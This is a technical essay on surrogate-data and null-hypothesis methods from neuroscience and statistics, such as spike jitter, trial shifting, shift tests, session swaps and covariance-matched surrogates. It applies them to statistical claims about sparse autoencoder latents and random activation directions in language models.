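Harrison and colleagues show the same thing in four simulations. Two neurons shared a high-firing or low-firing state, which had an even chance of flipping every 1,000, 100, 10 or 1 milliseconds, depending on the simulation. The relationship between the neurons was significant in all four simulations when tested against a null that kept only the total number of spikes. When tested against a null that jittered spikes in 20-millisecond windows, it was significant only in the 10- and 1-millisecond simulations.

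An experimenter who repeats a stimulus many times can also use trial shuffling, which pairs one neuron's spikes from one repetition with the other neuron's spikes from a different repetition. This preserves each neuron's average response to the stimulus but not any slow fluctuation that both neurons share on a single repetition. Amarasingham and colleagues simulated 100 one-second trials of two neurons that fired independently, except that both followed the same fluctuating rate, which averaged 50 spikes per second and varied differently on each trial. With unrelated rates, about 500 pairs of spikes would fall within a millisecond of each other. The simulation produced 575, and the trial-shuffling test rejected independence. But the formula for the rates implies that the shared fluctuations alone raise the expected number to about 550. The test was right to reject independence, because the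 neurons shared a fluctuating rate, but the rejection was not evidence of precise timing.

A common shortcut is to move each spike within a range centred on its original position, instead of within a fixed window. Amarasingham and colleagues argue against interpreting this as a hypothesis test. Every spike in the real data sits in the middle of its range, but spikes in a surrogate generally don't, so the real data are not another draw from the null model. Fixed windows have the kind of symmetry that Hemerik and Goeman require of a shuffle, because jittering a surrogate again gives the same set of possible datasets as jittering the original.

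Fixed windows also have a weakness, because a firing rate can change within a window. Amarasingham and colleagues therefore allow the rate to change steadily across each window by up to a chosen amount, such as 25%. They draw the surrogates from whichever permitted change produces the most coincidences, so a significant result would also be significant under any other permitted change.

### Six methods on the same artificial neurons

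The choice between these methods changed the results of Stella and colleagues more than tenfold. They looked for groups of neurons that fire repeatedly with the same delays, in patterns lasting up to 60 milliseconds. Their data came from 15-minute recordings of around 100 neurons in each of two macaque monkeys, made while the monkeys reached for an object and gripped it. They split the recordings by four trial types and six phases of the task, which gave 24 datasets per monkey.

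To measure false positives, they built two artificial versions of each dataset, 96 in all. The artificial neurons followed the changing firing rates of the real ones but otherwise fired independently of one another, so any significant pattern was a false positive. In one version, each neuron had a dead time, a minimum gap after every spike. In the other, the spikes were spaced as regularly as those of the real neurons, but with no minimum gap.

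They then compared six ways of making surrogates. All six roughly preserve the rise and fall of the firing rate, but they differ in what else they keep:

| Method | What it moves | Gaps between spikes | Dead time | Autocorrelation | Regular firing | Bursty firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform dithering | Each spike, by up to 25 ms | No | No | No | No | No |
| Uniform dithering with dead time | Each spike, but never too close to its neighbours | No | Yes | No | No | No |
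| Interval dithering | Each spike, following the neuron's usual gaps | Roughly | Yes | No | Roughly | Roughly |
| Joint-interval dithering | Each spike, following the neuron's usual pairs of successive gaps | Roughly | Yes | No | Roughly | Roughly |
| Trial shifting | All of a neuron's spikes in a trial, together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Window shuffling | Time bins, within fixed 50 ms windows | Roughly | No | Roughly | No | Roughly |

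(Autocorrelation is the way one spike changes the chance of another from the same neuron a little later.) With 5,000 surrogates per analysis, Stella and colleagues found these numbers of significant patterns:

| Method | Artificial, with dead time (48 datasets) | Artificial, regular (48 datasets) | Real, monkey N (24) | Real, monkey L (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform dithering | 522 | 302 | 203 | 121 |
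| Uniform dithering with dead time | about 14 | 52 | 14 | 14 |
| Interval dithering | about 14 | about 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Joint-interval dithering | about 14 | about 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Trial shifting | about 14 | about 9 | 7 | 14 |
| Window shuffling | about 14 | about 9 | 11 | 11 |

Uniform dithering was the classical choice, and several published studies had used it, but it fails because the spikes are binned afterwards. The pattern search divides time into 5-millisecond bins and records only whether a neuron fired in each one, so two spikes in the same bin count as one. Real neurons seldom fire twice in a bin, because they have a dead time after each spike and fire fairly regularly. Uniform dithering moves each spike without regard to its neighbours, so spikes often land in the same bin and all but one are lost.

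A neuron that fires steadily at 60 spikes per second produces three spikes in 50 milliseconds, each in a different one of the ten bins. If the surrogate scatters those spikes at random over the ten bins, they occupy 10 × (1 − 0.9³) = 2.71 bins on average. The surrogate has lost nearly 10% of its events, which matches the largest loss that Stella and colleagues found in real recordings. A pattern that needs one spike from each of three such neurons will therefore occur about a quarter less often in the surrogates. The real data then look unusual because the surrogates have too few spikes. In a simulation with 20 independent neurons, one kind of three-spike pattern had to repeat 28 times to be significant under trial shifting, but only 25 times under uniform dithering.

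Adding a dead time to the dithering solves the problem for neurons that have a dead time, but it helps less with neurons that merely fire regularly, which explains the 52 false patterns. At 100 spikes per second, the three methods that stop spikes from passing their neighbours leave almost half the spikes in their original bins. These surrogates retain some of the precise timing that they should destroy, so the test may miss real patterns.

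Stella and colleagues recommend trial shifting, which moves all of a neuron's spikes in one trial by the same random amount, up to 25 milliseconds either way, and draws a new amount for every neuron and trial. It did not produce noticeably fewer false patterns than its closest rivals, but it preserves each neuron's spike train exactly within a trial, loses almost no spikes, and is simple to explain. But the shift is centred on the original position, so Amarasingham and colleagues' objection to spike-centred jitter seems to apply here too. Of the six methods, window shuffling is the closest to an exact test.

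In the real recordings, trial shifting found 21 patterns across the two monkeys. None recurred in a different phase of the task, and most of those in monkey L occurred during the movement itself. The other methods, apart from uniform dithering, found nearly the same patterns, and Stella and colleagues take this agreement as confirmation that the patterns are real. That seems too confident, because the same methods found about 14 or 9 false patterns in an equal number of artificial datasets, so perhaps half of the 21 are false. All six methods also found some of the same false patterns in the artificial data, so agreement between methods doesn't guarantee that a pattern is real.

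### One latent a fixed distance after another

The corresponding claim about a language model is that one latent tends to fire exactly d tokens after another, or on the same token if d is 0. A researcher might take such a pair as a sign that the model carries information from the first position to the second. As before, the pattern might instead arise only because both latents are active in the same stretch of text.

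*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar distinction between slow and fast. It treats language as the product of high-level variables, such as meaning and intent, that stay much the same throughout a passage, and low-level variables, such as a word's grammatical gender, that belong to a single token. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence for the slow part in single latents. It measured how much of the increase in a model's activations along a latent's direction remained some tokens after the latent fired. The increase faded more slowly in natural documents than in a shuffled control. A claim about a fixed distance has to show an effect beyond this general persistence, which a null that treats tokens as independent does not include.

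Interval jitter does, and it transfers almost unchanged. As a proposal, not an established test:

1. Cut each document into windows of, say, 20 tokens, without looking at the latents.
2. In each window, move the first latent's activations to randomly chosen positions, all different. Leave the second latent alone.
3. Count how often the second latent is active exactly d tokens after the first, and compare the real count with the surrogates.

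Unlike the fixed-total shuffles that ecologists use, this method doesn't require anyone to label the text as code or prose, because a 20-token window nearly always lies within one or the other. It also avoids a problem that neuroscientists have with bins. *Test Statistics for the Identification of Assembly Neurons in Parallel Spike Trains* (Picado Muiño and Borgelt, 2015) points out that two spikes can be very close together and still fall on either side of a bin boundary, so the analysis misses them. Token positions are whole numbers, so two latents are either active on the same token or not.

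The positions in step 2 must all be different. Latents are coded as active or inactive on each token, so two activations placed on the same token would count as one, and events would be lost as they are with spikes. Suppose two unrelated latents are each active on exactly 2 of every 20 tokens. If a program scatters the activations independently, each latent in the surrogates is active on an average of 1.95 tokens per window, and coincidences fall by about 5%. In a sample where 10,000 coincidences should occur by chance, the real data would be about five standard deviations above the surrogates, even though the latents are unrelated. For latents active on half of all tokens, the surrogates would lose 36% of their coincidences. The loss is very small for latents that are active once in thousands of tokens, unless their activations come in bursts.

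Jittering spikes within fixed windows can still put several in the same bin. *Analysis of spiking synchrony in visual cortex* used interval jitter with 20-millisecond windows on recordings that had at most one spike per millisecond, and the jittered versions could have several. An easy fix is to draw a new position whenever a jittered spike lands in an occupied bin, as Walker and Newhall (2018) did in *Inferring information flow in spike-train data sets using a trial-shuffle method*.

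The number of tests is a bigger problem. An SAE with 16,000 latents has about 256 million ordered pairs, and each pair needs a separate test at every distance. Stella and colleagues kept their search manageable by grouping patterns by number of spikes, number of repetitions and duration, then testing each group instead of each pattern. Researchers could similarly group pairs of latents, for instance by how often each latent fires.

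### Grammar

Jittering assumes that an event could equally well have happened a few positions earlier or later. That seems a reasonable approximation for some latents. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that latents for concepts often fire at scattered positions across a passage. But many latents depend on the particular word. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) selected groups of latents for grammatical categories such as nouns, and most groups were active on at least 95% of unseen tokens in their category. The groups were not very exclusive, averaging 0.27 on a scale where 0.06 is chance and 1 means that a group fires only on its own category.

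Suppose one latent fires on the word "the" and another on nouns. Nouns make up 20% of all tokens, and 60% of the occurrences of "the" come directly before a noun. Out of 100 firings of the first latent, the second will follow immediately 60 times. Jittering would give about 20, with a standard deviation of 4. The observed count is ten standard deviations above chance, but it reflects only English word order.

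Harrison and colleagues recommend changing the null hypothesis when the data contain precise timing that isn't of interest. Pattern jitter, for example, preserves dead times and bursts within each spike train. The equivalent for latents would be to move an activation only to another token of the same part of speech in the same window, or even only to another occurrence of the same word. In the example, the activations would move only from one "the" to another, the surrogates would average about 60, and the effect would vanish.

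The drawback is that an activation may have nowhere to move. If "the" makes up 5% of the text, a window of 20 tokens contains only one on average. A window of 100 tokens contains five, but the topic may change within it. If a latent fires on every "the" and nowhere else, no window is long enough, because every position its activations could move to is already occupied. A null result is correct in that case, because the text alone determines the distance between activations. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched latents to single tokens in 474 cases, including "operatorname" and "mathbf", two commands for typesetting mathematics. An opening brace normally comes straight after either command, so a latent for the command and a latent for the brace will fire one token apart regardless of what the model does with them.

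A researcher can check for this by running the same distance analysis on the words themselves. Computational linguists have a null for this. *Lexical Co-occurrence, Statistical Significance, and Word Association* (2010) compares the distances between two words with their distances after randomly shuffling the words within each document, which preserves how often each word occurs in it. This amounts to jittering with a window as long as the document. It suits linguists because the things they want to find include idiom and grammar, but these are the less interesting explanation when the claim is about what a model computes.

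Some one-token gaps arise because a language model predicts the next token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes 114 latents in one late layer that raise or lower the chances of sets of next tokens that share a first letter. A latent that promotes words beginning with "b" will tend to fire one token before any latent that responds to such words. This gap reflects the model's next-token prediction in general rather than a special link between the two latents.

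The dictionary itself can also produce precise timing. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that training an SAE with too few active latents per token favours cutting a continuous region of activations into pieces, so that even neighbouring points activate entirely different latents. If the model's state drifts slowly through such a region, one latent will switch off just as another switches on, which would look like a precise sequence even though nothing in the model has changed abruptly. Repeating the test with a second SAE is a partial check. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* compared two kinds of SAE on the same model and found that they gave broadly similar results for how many layers depended on a token's latent for 93% of code and mathematics tokens, but for only 29% of function words such as "the" and "of". Distances between latents for function words therefore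 need this check most.

### Text has no repeated trials

Trial shuffling and trial shifting both rely on dozens of repetitions of the same task. *Surrogate spike train generation through dithering in operational time* notes that trial shuffling needs trials that come from an identical random process, and that this limitation led neuroscientists to develop dithering. Ordinary documents don't meet this requirement, because token 50 of a recipe doesn't correspond to token 50 of a court ruling. Running one document many times doesn't help either, since a model computes the same activations each time it is given the same text.

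Trial shifting doesn't need repeated trials if a researcher shifts a latent's whole sequence of activations along each document, much as in the shift tests for slowly varying signals. But its main advantage doesn't carry over, because the gaps between a latent's activations come largely from the text, whereas those in a spike train come largely from the neuron's need for time to recover and so still make sense after a shift. If a latent fires on nouns, shifting its activations by three tokens puts them on verbs and commas, which destroys its relation to every other latent that follows grammar.

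Templates can supply something closer to real trials. A researcher could write one sentence with slots for a person, a place and an object, fill it in 100 ways, and pair the first latent's activations on one version with the second latent's on another. Every version has the same grammar at every position, so the shuffle preserves coincidences due to grammar but removes any link through the particular words in the slots. The versions have to line up exactly, and a name that the model splits into two tokens would shift every later token. Paraphrases don't line up, so they can't be used for this shuffle, but they can show whether the distance between two latents stays the same when the wording changes.

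## Slow signals that correlate by accident

A spike happens at a definite moment, but many signals drift. A mouse's running speed changes over minutes, and a neuron's recorded firing rate changes as the electrode slips or the animal tires. Two drifting signals often correlate strongly even when they are unrelated. The statistician Udny Yule (1926) called these nonsense correlations. One of his examples paired the mortality rate with the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England, both of which fell for decades.

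In the extreme case, each series rises or falls steadily throughout. Any two such series have a correlation close to 1 or −1, whatever they measure. Measuring them more often doesn't add independent evidence, because the extra measurements come from the same rise or fall.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons whose firing rates drifted over 200 trials, along with a behavioural variable that had no connection to them. A standard regression test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations.

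### What a drifting series is worth

The lag-one autocorrelation of a series, a, is the correlation between each value and the next. In the simplest kind of drift, the correlation between values k steps apart is aᵏ, so it fades steadily with distance. Let ρₓ(k) and ρᵧ(k) be the autocorrelations of two unrelated series at distance k. If both series have n points, the variance of the correlation between them is roughly

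(1/n) × [1 + 2 × the sum of ρₓ(k)ρᵧ(k) over all distances k].

For independent points it would be 1/n. When both series fade as aᵏ, the bracket equals (1 + a²)/(1 − a²), so the n points carry as much information as

n(1 − a²)/(1 + a²)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. With 1,000 points and a = 0.9, it is 1,000 × 0.19/1.81, or about 105. With a = 0.99, it is about 10.

A test that assumes 1,000 independent points counts any correlation beyond ±0.062 as significant at the 5% level. With only 105 effective points, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.098, so the test would count more than half of all unrelated pairs as significantly correlated.

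Shuffling individual time points makes the same mistake. The shuffled series has no autocorrelation, so every product in the sum is zero and the surrogate correlations have a standard deviation of only 0.032. The real correlation comes from a distribution three times as wide, so it looks extreme next to the surrogates.

The formula is more useful as a warning than as a correction, because real drift rarely fades as neatly as the formula assumes. Harris tried a related remedy, fitting a simple model of the drift and testing only what the model failed to predict. The test still produced too many false positives because the simulated neurons did not follow the model closely enough.

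### Mouse neurons and the price of Bitcoin

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, demonstrated the problem on real recordings of 40,010 neurons in 58 mice watching images on a screen. Meijer compared each neuron's firing rate, minute by minute, with the price of Bitcoin at the time, and found a significant correlation for 70.5% of the neurons. The figure was 68.8% for Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, and 4.9% for a list of random numbers. The random numbers gave the correct false-positive rate because they do not drift, and the standard test is valid as long as one of the two series has no autocorrelation.

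After a Bonferroni correction for the number of neurons, 34.7% of them still appeared to encode Bitcoin's price, because each test was invalid. Removing slow price movements, with cycles longer than about three hours, greatly reduced the number of significant neurons.

Shuffling the price's time points left 41.5% of the correlations significant. Meijer's description suggests that the shuffle test counted correlations in only one direction, which alone would remove nearly half of them, so the lower figure may not mean that shuffling partly worked.

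### Redrawing, swapping and shifting

Harris defines two series as unrelated if, over many repeats of the experiment, the whole history of one is independent of the whole history of the other. Under this definition, a single session is closer to one observation than to hundreds, so a researcher who has only one session needs a further assumption to test whether the series are related.

The safest assumption is one the researcher has built into the experiment. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a task in which pictures appear mostly on the left for about 100 trials, then mostly on the right, and so on. If the electrode loses a neuron after the first 100 trials, and those were a "left" block, the neuron will seem to prefer the left. But the experimenter chose the blocks by a random rule and can use the same rule to generate new sequences, called pseudosessions.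 The recording stays the same, so every comparison includes its drift. The test is exact because the real sequence was also drawn from that rule. Harris notes that only this method can show a causal effect.

This method fails if the stimuli depend on the animal's earlier actions, because a newly drawn stimulus sequence may not fit those actions. Harris and Miller (2023) developed a version called conditional randomisation for this case.

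Running speed and other spontaneous behaviour follow no known rule, but a researcher can pair the neural activity from each session with the behaviour from another. With S sessions there are S! possible pairings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/S!. Harris asks for at least five sessions, which give 120 pairings. The sessions must take place under the same conditions, and even then a significant result does not show causation. For example, if recording quality and the animal's performance both decline from day to day, each session's neural activity will match that session's behaviour best.

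A researcher with only one session can use the linear shift test, which compares the middle part of one series with the simultaneous part of a second series, then with parts of the second series up to N steps earlier or later. The test assumes that the second series is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over the session. If m of the 2N + 1 comparisons, including the unshifted one, show an association at least as strong as the unshifted one, the p-value is m/(N + 1).

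Using m/(2N + 1) as the p-value can make it too small by a factor of almost two. In *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020), Harris proves the safer bound, m/(N + 1). For N = 19, the proof limits the chance that the unshifted comparison is the strongest of all 39. Two positions less than 20 steps apart cannot both be the strongest within 19 steps on either side, so at most one of any 20 consecutive positions can be. If the series is stationary and unrelated to the other, every position has the same chance of being the strongest in its window, so that chance is at most 1/20.

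Harris tried the test on pairs of on-or-off series. Each series ran for 300 steps and had a 10% chance at each step of jumping to a random state. Their lag-one autocorrelation is 0.9, so for measuring the correlation between two series, 300 steps are equivalent to about 31 independent steps. The test found a relationship in 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs and in 869 of 1,000 related ones.

Both session swaps and shifts worked on Meijer's data. Session swaps, which compared each neuron with 1,000 stretches of price history from other dates, left 5.6% of neurons significant, and linear shifts left 4.2%. The linear-shift result was partly luck, since the price of Bitcoin is far from stationary.

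Many researchers use circular shifts, which move the end of a series round to its beginning. Circular shifts use all the data and form a mathematical group, as Hemerik and Goeman require. But a drifting series rarely ends where it began, so nearly every shifted copy contains a sudden jump where the two ends meet. The jump makes the copy a worse match for a smooth signal, so the real pairing looks better than it should. In Harris's simulations, circular shifts produced many more false positives than linear shifts. The jump matters less when the series is much longer than the timescale of its drift, but the method is at best approximate.

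Testing on held-out data, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not rule out accidental correlations between slow signals. Harris trained a predictor on some trials and tested it on others. When the test trials were chosen at random, unrelated neurons improved the prediction in 100% of simulations. When the test trials were continuous stretches of the session, unrelated neurons still improved it in 54% of simulations for a variable that switched in blocks and 92% for one that drifted. Training on some tokens of a document and testing on others creates the same problem, so researchers should hold out whole documents instead.

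### Latents and labels along a document

A latent that responds to a text's topic or tone will change slowly over a document, and so will many of the labels a researcher might compare it with, such as ratings of how formal or hostile each passage is. Because both change slowly, they will often correlate by accident.

Suppose a researcher has 50 documents of 1,000 tokens each and a label that is constant within each document, such as whether the author is a lawyer. If the latent's activations on two tokens from the same document have a correlation of only 0.1, the bracket in the variance formula is about 1 + 999 × 0.1, or 100.9, so the 50,000 tokens are equivalent to about 500 independent ones. In a test that treats tokens as independent, a chance association one standard deviation from zero would look about ten standard deviations from zero.

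The remedy is to shuffle labels between whole documents. If the label is constant within a document, the researcher randomly reassigns the labels among documents. If it varies, each document gets another document's label sequence, cut to the same length. This is Harris's session swap, and it preserves the drift in both series and any trend that all documents share. For example, if a latent fires at the start of every email and the label marks greetings, the surrogates will show the same agreement, and the researcher will correctly attribute it to position.

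Documents are easy to obtain, so the 1/S! limit that troubles neuroscientists hardly matters. Conditions are harder to match, so swaps should stay within one type of text, as the token trades do in the co-occurrence test.

Researchers can also use Harris's preferred method, because they control what the model reads. To test whether a latent responds to French, they could take a document with a translation of every passage, choose the language of each passage by coin toss, and record the latent's average activation in each language. Each new set of coin tosses gives a pseudosession. The test is invalid if the text depends on the model's earlier output, as in a conversation where the user's next message responds to the model's last reply. Harris and Miller developed conditional randomisation for that situation.

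### How activations change over a sequence

A shift test along a document needs at least one stationary series, and *Priors in Time* provides evidence that a language model's activations are not stationary. The paper compares two models' activations on texts from the Pile with two artificial references.

They first measured how varied the activations are at each position. They took the activations at, say, the hundredth token of many texts, scaled them to the same length, and averaged the squared cosine similarity over all pairs. The reciprocal of this average estimates the number of directions in use; for example, activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions give k. The estimate rose steadily along the sequence. When they shuffled the positions within each text, which keeps its activations but destroys their order, the estimate stayed nearly constant.

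This supports the claim that activations become more varied, but gives little evidence about why. Shuffling positions was bound to give a flat line, because every position then holds a random selection from the whole text. The paper takes the rise to mean that the model needs more concepts to represent a longer context, but the rise might also come partly from position alone. Shuffling the activations afterwards can't separate these explanations, but feeding the model texts with shuffled words would help.

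The second reference is for the similarity between each activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. The researchers arranged the similarities in a position-by-position table, then replaced each entry with the average for pairs the same distance apart. This keeps the average similarity at each distance but removes any dependence on where in the text the pair occurs. In the real table, the similarities changed noticeably with position. The averaged table shows what a stationary pattern would look like, but it gives no p-value because it is a single fixed reference rather than a random draw.

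Researchers can avoid the problem in a shift test by shifting the label instead of the latent. If the excerpts start at random points in long texts, a label that depends only on the text should be close to stationary.

*Priors in Time* also found that the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. Standard SAEs ignore this dependence because their training objective treats each token separately. The paper therefore introduces a method that splits each activation into a part predictable from the context and a new part. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow component of the activations, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard SAEs. Standard SAE latents are thus probably less prone to nonsense correlations than the slow signals the new method extracts.

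In 50 short stories with labelled events, the predictable part was much more similar between two tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. But tokens from the same event are also closer together, so any slow drift would produce such a difference. Repeating the comparison with event boundaries from other stories would show how much of the difference depends on the events themselves.

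### Drift that is already in the text

Some of the drift is already in the text before any model reads it. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, studied 28 books using GloVe, an older system that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. They removed very common and very rare words and found the 20 directions along which each book's remaining words varied most. For each direction, they marked the top 5% of words and measured the gaps between them in the text. Their measure of burstiness is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the mean gap. It would be √0.95, or about 0.975, if the marked words were scattered independently.

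The books had an average burstiness of 1.22. The burstiest direction in *War and Peace* scored 2.02. It contrasted words for physical action with words for moral reflection, and the action words were concentrated in the battle and campaign chapters.

Degli Esposti and Montemurro used two null models. One shuffled the words, which leaves the vocabulary and the 20 directions unchanged but destroys their order. The other replaced each word with its frequency rank and reordered the book so that the ranks had the same long-range memory as the original. The real books were burstier than both nulls in all 560 combinations of book and direction, by about 26% on average. The two nulls gave nearly the same results.

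So memory in word frequency does not explain why related words cluster. That is a fairly weak alternative explanation, since words of similar frequency need not have similar meanings. A stricter test would shuffle words only within chapters, to show how much of the clustering comes from chapters having different subjects.

The drift is slight but lasts a long time. The average autocorrelation was 0.099 for neighbouring words, 0.030 for words 10 apart and 0.011 for words 100 apart (about 300 words of the original text). When both series have autocorrelation that fades like this, the products in the variance formula are tiny and the effective sample size is close to the real one. But if the other series is a label that barely changes over a few hundred words, the bracketed term is nearly 5, so the effective sample size is about a fifth of the real one. Slow labels are therefore risky even for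 latents that seem to follow individual words.

Neither null can be applied directly to a language model. A word's GloVe vector is the same wherever the word occurs, but a model's activations depend on the preceding text, so shuffling the words changes the activations themselves as well as their order.

### Models from the same family

The same mistake can occur without time series. Suppose an ecologist adds fertiliser to one pond, leaves another alone, and takes 50 water samples from each. The 100 samples describe the two ponds well, but they are weak evidence about the effect of fertiliser, because the ponds may have differed anyway. Stuart Hurlbert (1984) called this mistake of treating repeated measurements of one unit as independent units pseudoreplication. Treating Meijer's neurons as independent is an example, because all the neurons in a recording are compared with the same stretch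 of Bitcoin's price. So is treating thousands of latents from one SAE as independent, if the claim is about what training produces in general.

Language models come in families with similar architecture and training data, so they aren't independent units either. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) compared 21 models from five families to find which measures of shared representation between languages predict transfer. Transfer is how well a model trained on a task in English performs it in other languages. Average neuron-wise correlation, which measures how similarly each neuron responds to a sentence and its translation, had a rank correlation of 0.84 with transfer (p < 0.001).

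Holmström and colleagues then shuffled the transfer scores only within each family, which keeps the differences between families and tests whether the measure also ranks models within a family. The p-value rose to 0.40. They write that their effective sample for comparisons between families is "closer to five" than to 21.

The within-family result does not show that neuron-wise correlation is useless. Families that share more between languages may transfer better for that reason, and the stricter shuffle would then hide a real effect, an instance of the Narcissus effect. The shuffle also has little power, and the one family with a single model contributes nothing to the test.

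Only one of the four measures passed the stricter test. That measure is how often a token's nearest neighbours in activation space belong to other languages, and its p-value was 0.014, just above the 0.0125 that a Bonferroni correction for four measures would require. Larger models within a family tend to have both more sharing and better transfer, so shuffling within families does not by itself rule out size as the explanation. Holmström and colleagues did control for size across all 21 models, and the correlation remained high at 0.84.

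## Population structure: random data with matched means and covariances

Neuroscientists often record hundreds of neurons at once and look for patterns in their joint activity, such as a weighted sum of firing rates that follows an animal's decision. In *Structure in neural population recordings: an expected byproduct of simpler phenomena?*, Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) worried that many of these patterns might follow from simpler, undisputed facts. Single neurons are tuned, meaning they fire more in some experimental conditions than in others. Their firing rates change smoothly over time. Neurons are also correlated, so a hundred of them vary in far fewer than a hundred independent ways.

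If two neurons have equal variance and a correlation of r, the best straight line through their joint activity captures (1 + r)/2 of the variance. When r is 0.98, the line captures 99%.

Suppose an ordinary shuffle reduces the correlation to r = 0.22. The line then captures only 61% of the variance in the shuffled data, and the figure of about 99% in the real data looks like a discovery. But the line would also capture about 99% in surrogates that kept the correlation, so the researcher has learned only that the two neurons are correlated.

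### Keeping three covariances at once

The data form a three-dimensional table, or tensor, with one entry for each time, neuron and condition. *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, Keji Li's editorial on the work, matches the three simple facts to the three dimensions of this table. To measure smoothness, for example, a researcher picks two time points, multiplies the deviations from the mean at those points, and averages the product over all neurons and conditions. Repeating this for every pair of time points gives the covariance across times. The covariances across neurons and across conditions are computed the same way.

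Elsayed and Cunningham made three kinds of surrogate, each stricter than the last:

- Surrogate T keeps the means and the covariance across times.
- Surrogate TN also keeps the covariance across neurons.
- Surrogate TNC also keeps the covariance across conditions.

Corrected Fisher randomisation is one of two methods proposed for making random data that match the means and covariances of the original data. It first shuffles each neuron's responses among the conditions at random, which destroys the coordination between neurons. It then takes weighted sums of the shuffled neurons' responses, with weights chosen to bring the means and covariances as close as possible to the originals.

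The other method, tensor maximum entropy, draws entirely new data. Many distributions have the required means and covariances, and the method uses the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random of them and so adds no further structure. This turns out to be a normal distribution with a fairly simple form. The researcher finds the main patterns of variation over time, across neurons and across conditions, and gives every combination of one pattern from each a random strength. For the i-th time pattern, the j-th neuron pattern and the k-th condition pattern, the variance of that strength is

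1/(aᵢ + bⱼ + cₖ),

where the method solves for the values of a, b and c that reproduce all three covariances. Individual surrogates scatter around the target covariances and match them only on average.

### Decisions, stimuli and reaching movements

Elsayed and Cunningham applied the test to two published findings. The first concerned the prefrontal cortex of monkeys making a decision about a stimulus. Most neurons there respond to a mixture of things, but researchers had found weighted sums of neurons, called readouts, that seemed to separate the stimulus from the decision. Only the decision readout was better than expected from the surrogates.

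The prefrontal cortex may still carry information about the stimulus despite this result. The surrogates keep the covariance across conditions, so if similar stimuli evoke similar responses in the data, they also do so in the surrogates. A good stimulus readout is therefore expected from correlated, tuned neurons and isn't evidence of further organisation in the population.

The second finding came from the motor cortex of monkeys making reaching movements. Researchers had proposed that the neural population behaves like a dynamical system, in which the current state determines how the activity changes next. In the simplest version, the rate of change is a fixed matrix multiplied by the current state, and the test statistic is how much of the observed change this equation explains. Smooth, correlated activity fits such an equation fairly well whatever produces it. The real recordings still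 fitted better than the TNC surrogates, so the features those surrogates preserve do not fully explain the evidence for dynamics.

*Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* later used tensor maximum entropy in the same way. It fitted a network model to the activity that follows the end of a sound, then refitted the model to surrogates with the same correlations across times, neurons and stimuli. The model explained significantly more of the variance in the real data than in the surrogates. Refitting matters because a model fitted only to the real recordings would naturally do worse on other data.

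Elsayed and Cunningham acknowledge that deciding which features count as basic is a matter of judgement. If the dynamics of motor cortex cause its neurons to correlate, a null model that preserves the correlations also preserves part of the effect, much as fixing species totals can hide competition. A researcher might also want to explain the basic features themselves. *Randomness with constraints*, a review of random models in biology, describes networks with random connections and balanced excitation and inhibition that reproduced patterns of selectivity and correlation seen in mouse cortex without any tuning. The features that a TNC surrogate preserves may therefore not require specially organised wiring.

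A language model's activations could fill a similar table, with axes for token position, activation coordinate and prompt. The prompts would have to line up position by position, which in practice means using templates. Most work on language models has matched only the covariance across coordinates, and even that changes several results.

### Pushing activations in random directions

Researchers can test whether a direction matters in a model by pushing an activation along it and measuring how much the output changes. An obvious baseline is the change caused by a push of the same length in a random direction. The random direction is usually isotropic, which means that every direction in the space is equally likely.

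Isotropic directions are a weak comparison because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose ten perpendicular directions in a 768-dimensional space together carry half the variance, and the other 758 share the rest. An isotropic direction captures on average 1/768 of the variance, or 0.13%. A direction drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations captures about 18 times as much. The model's activations thus vary little along most isotropic directions, and training may well have made the model insensitive to them.

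Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared several kinds of random direction on about two million tokens. They moved activations in the middle of GPT-2 small along each direction and measured the change in next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. Covariance-matched directions changed the output more than isotropic ones.

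Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier attempt at matching. Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, then pushed each real activation towards a random one. The direction of this push is the random activation minus the real one, so the push partly erases what the real activation represented. SAE latent directions don't do this, so the comparison was unfair. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two random activations, neither of which was the activation being pushed. These directions had a smaller effect.

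The correction also removed apparent evidence that the model is especially sensitive to something in real activations, perhaps true features. That evidence came from the earlier experiment, in which a push towards another real activation changed the output more than a push towards a covariance-matched random one. The gap almost disappeared when Lee and Heimersheim instead used differences between two real activations and differences between two random ones, so it probably depended on subtracting the original activation.

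Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in an isotropic random direction, which suggested that SAE errors are unusually harmful. Moving the activation in a covariance-matched random direction generally had an effect much closer to the SAE's, and at layer 6 the two effects were nearly the same. The match was worse at some other layers, so covariance may not explain the whole effect.

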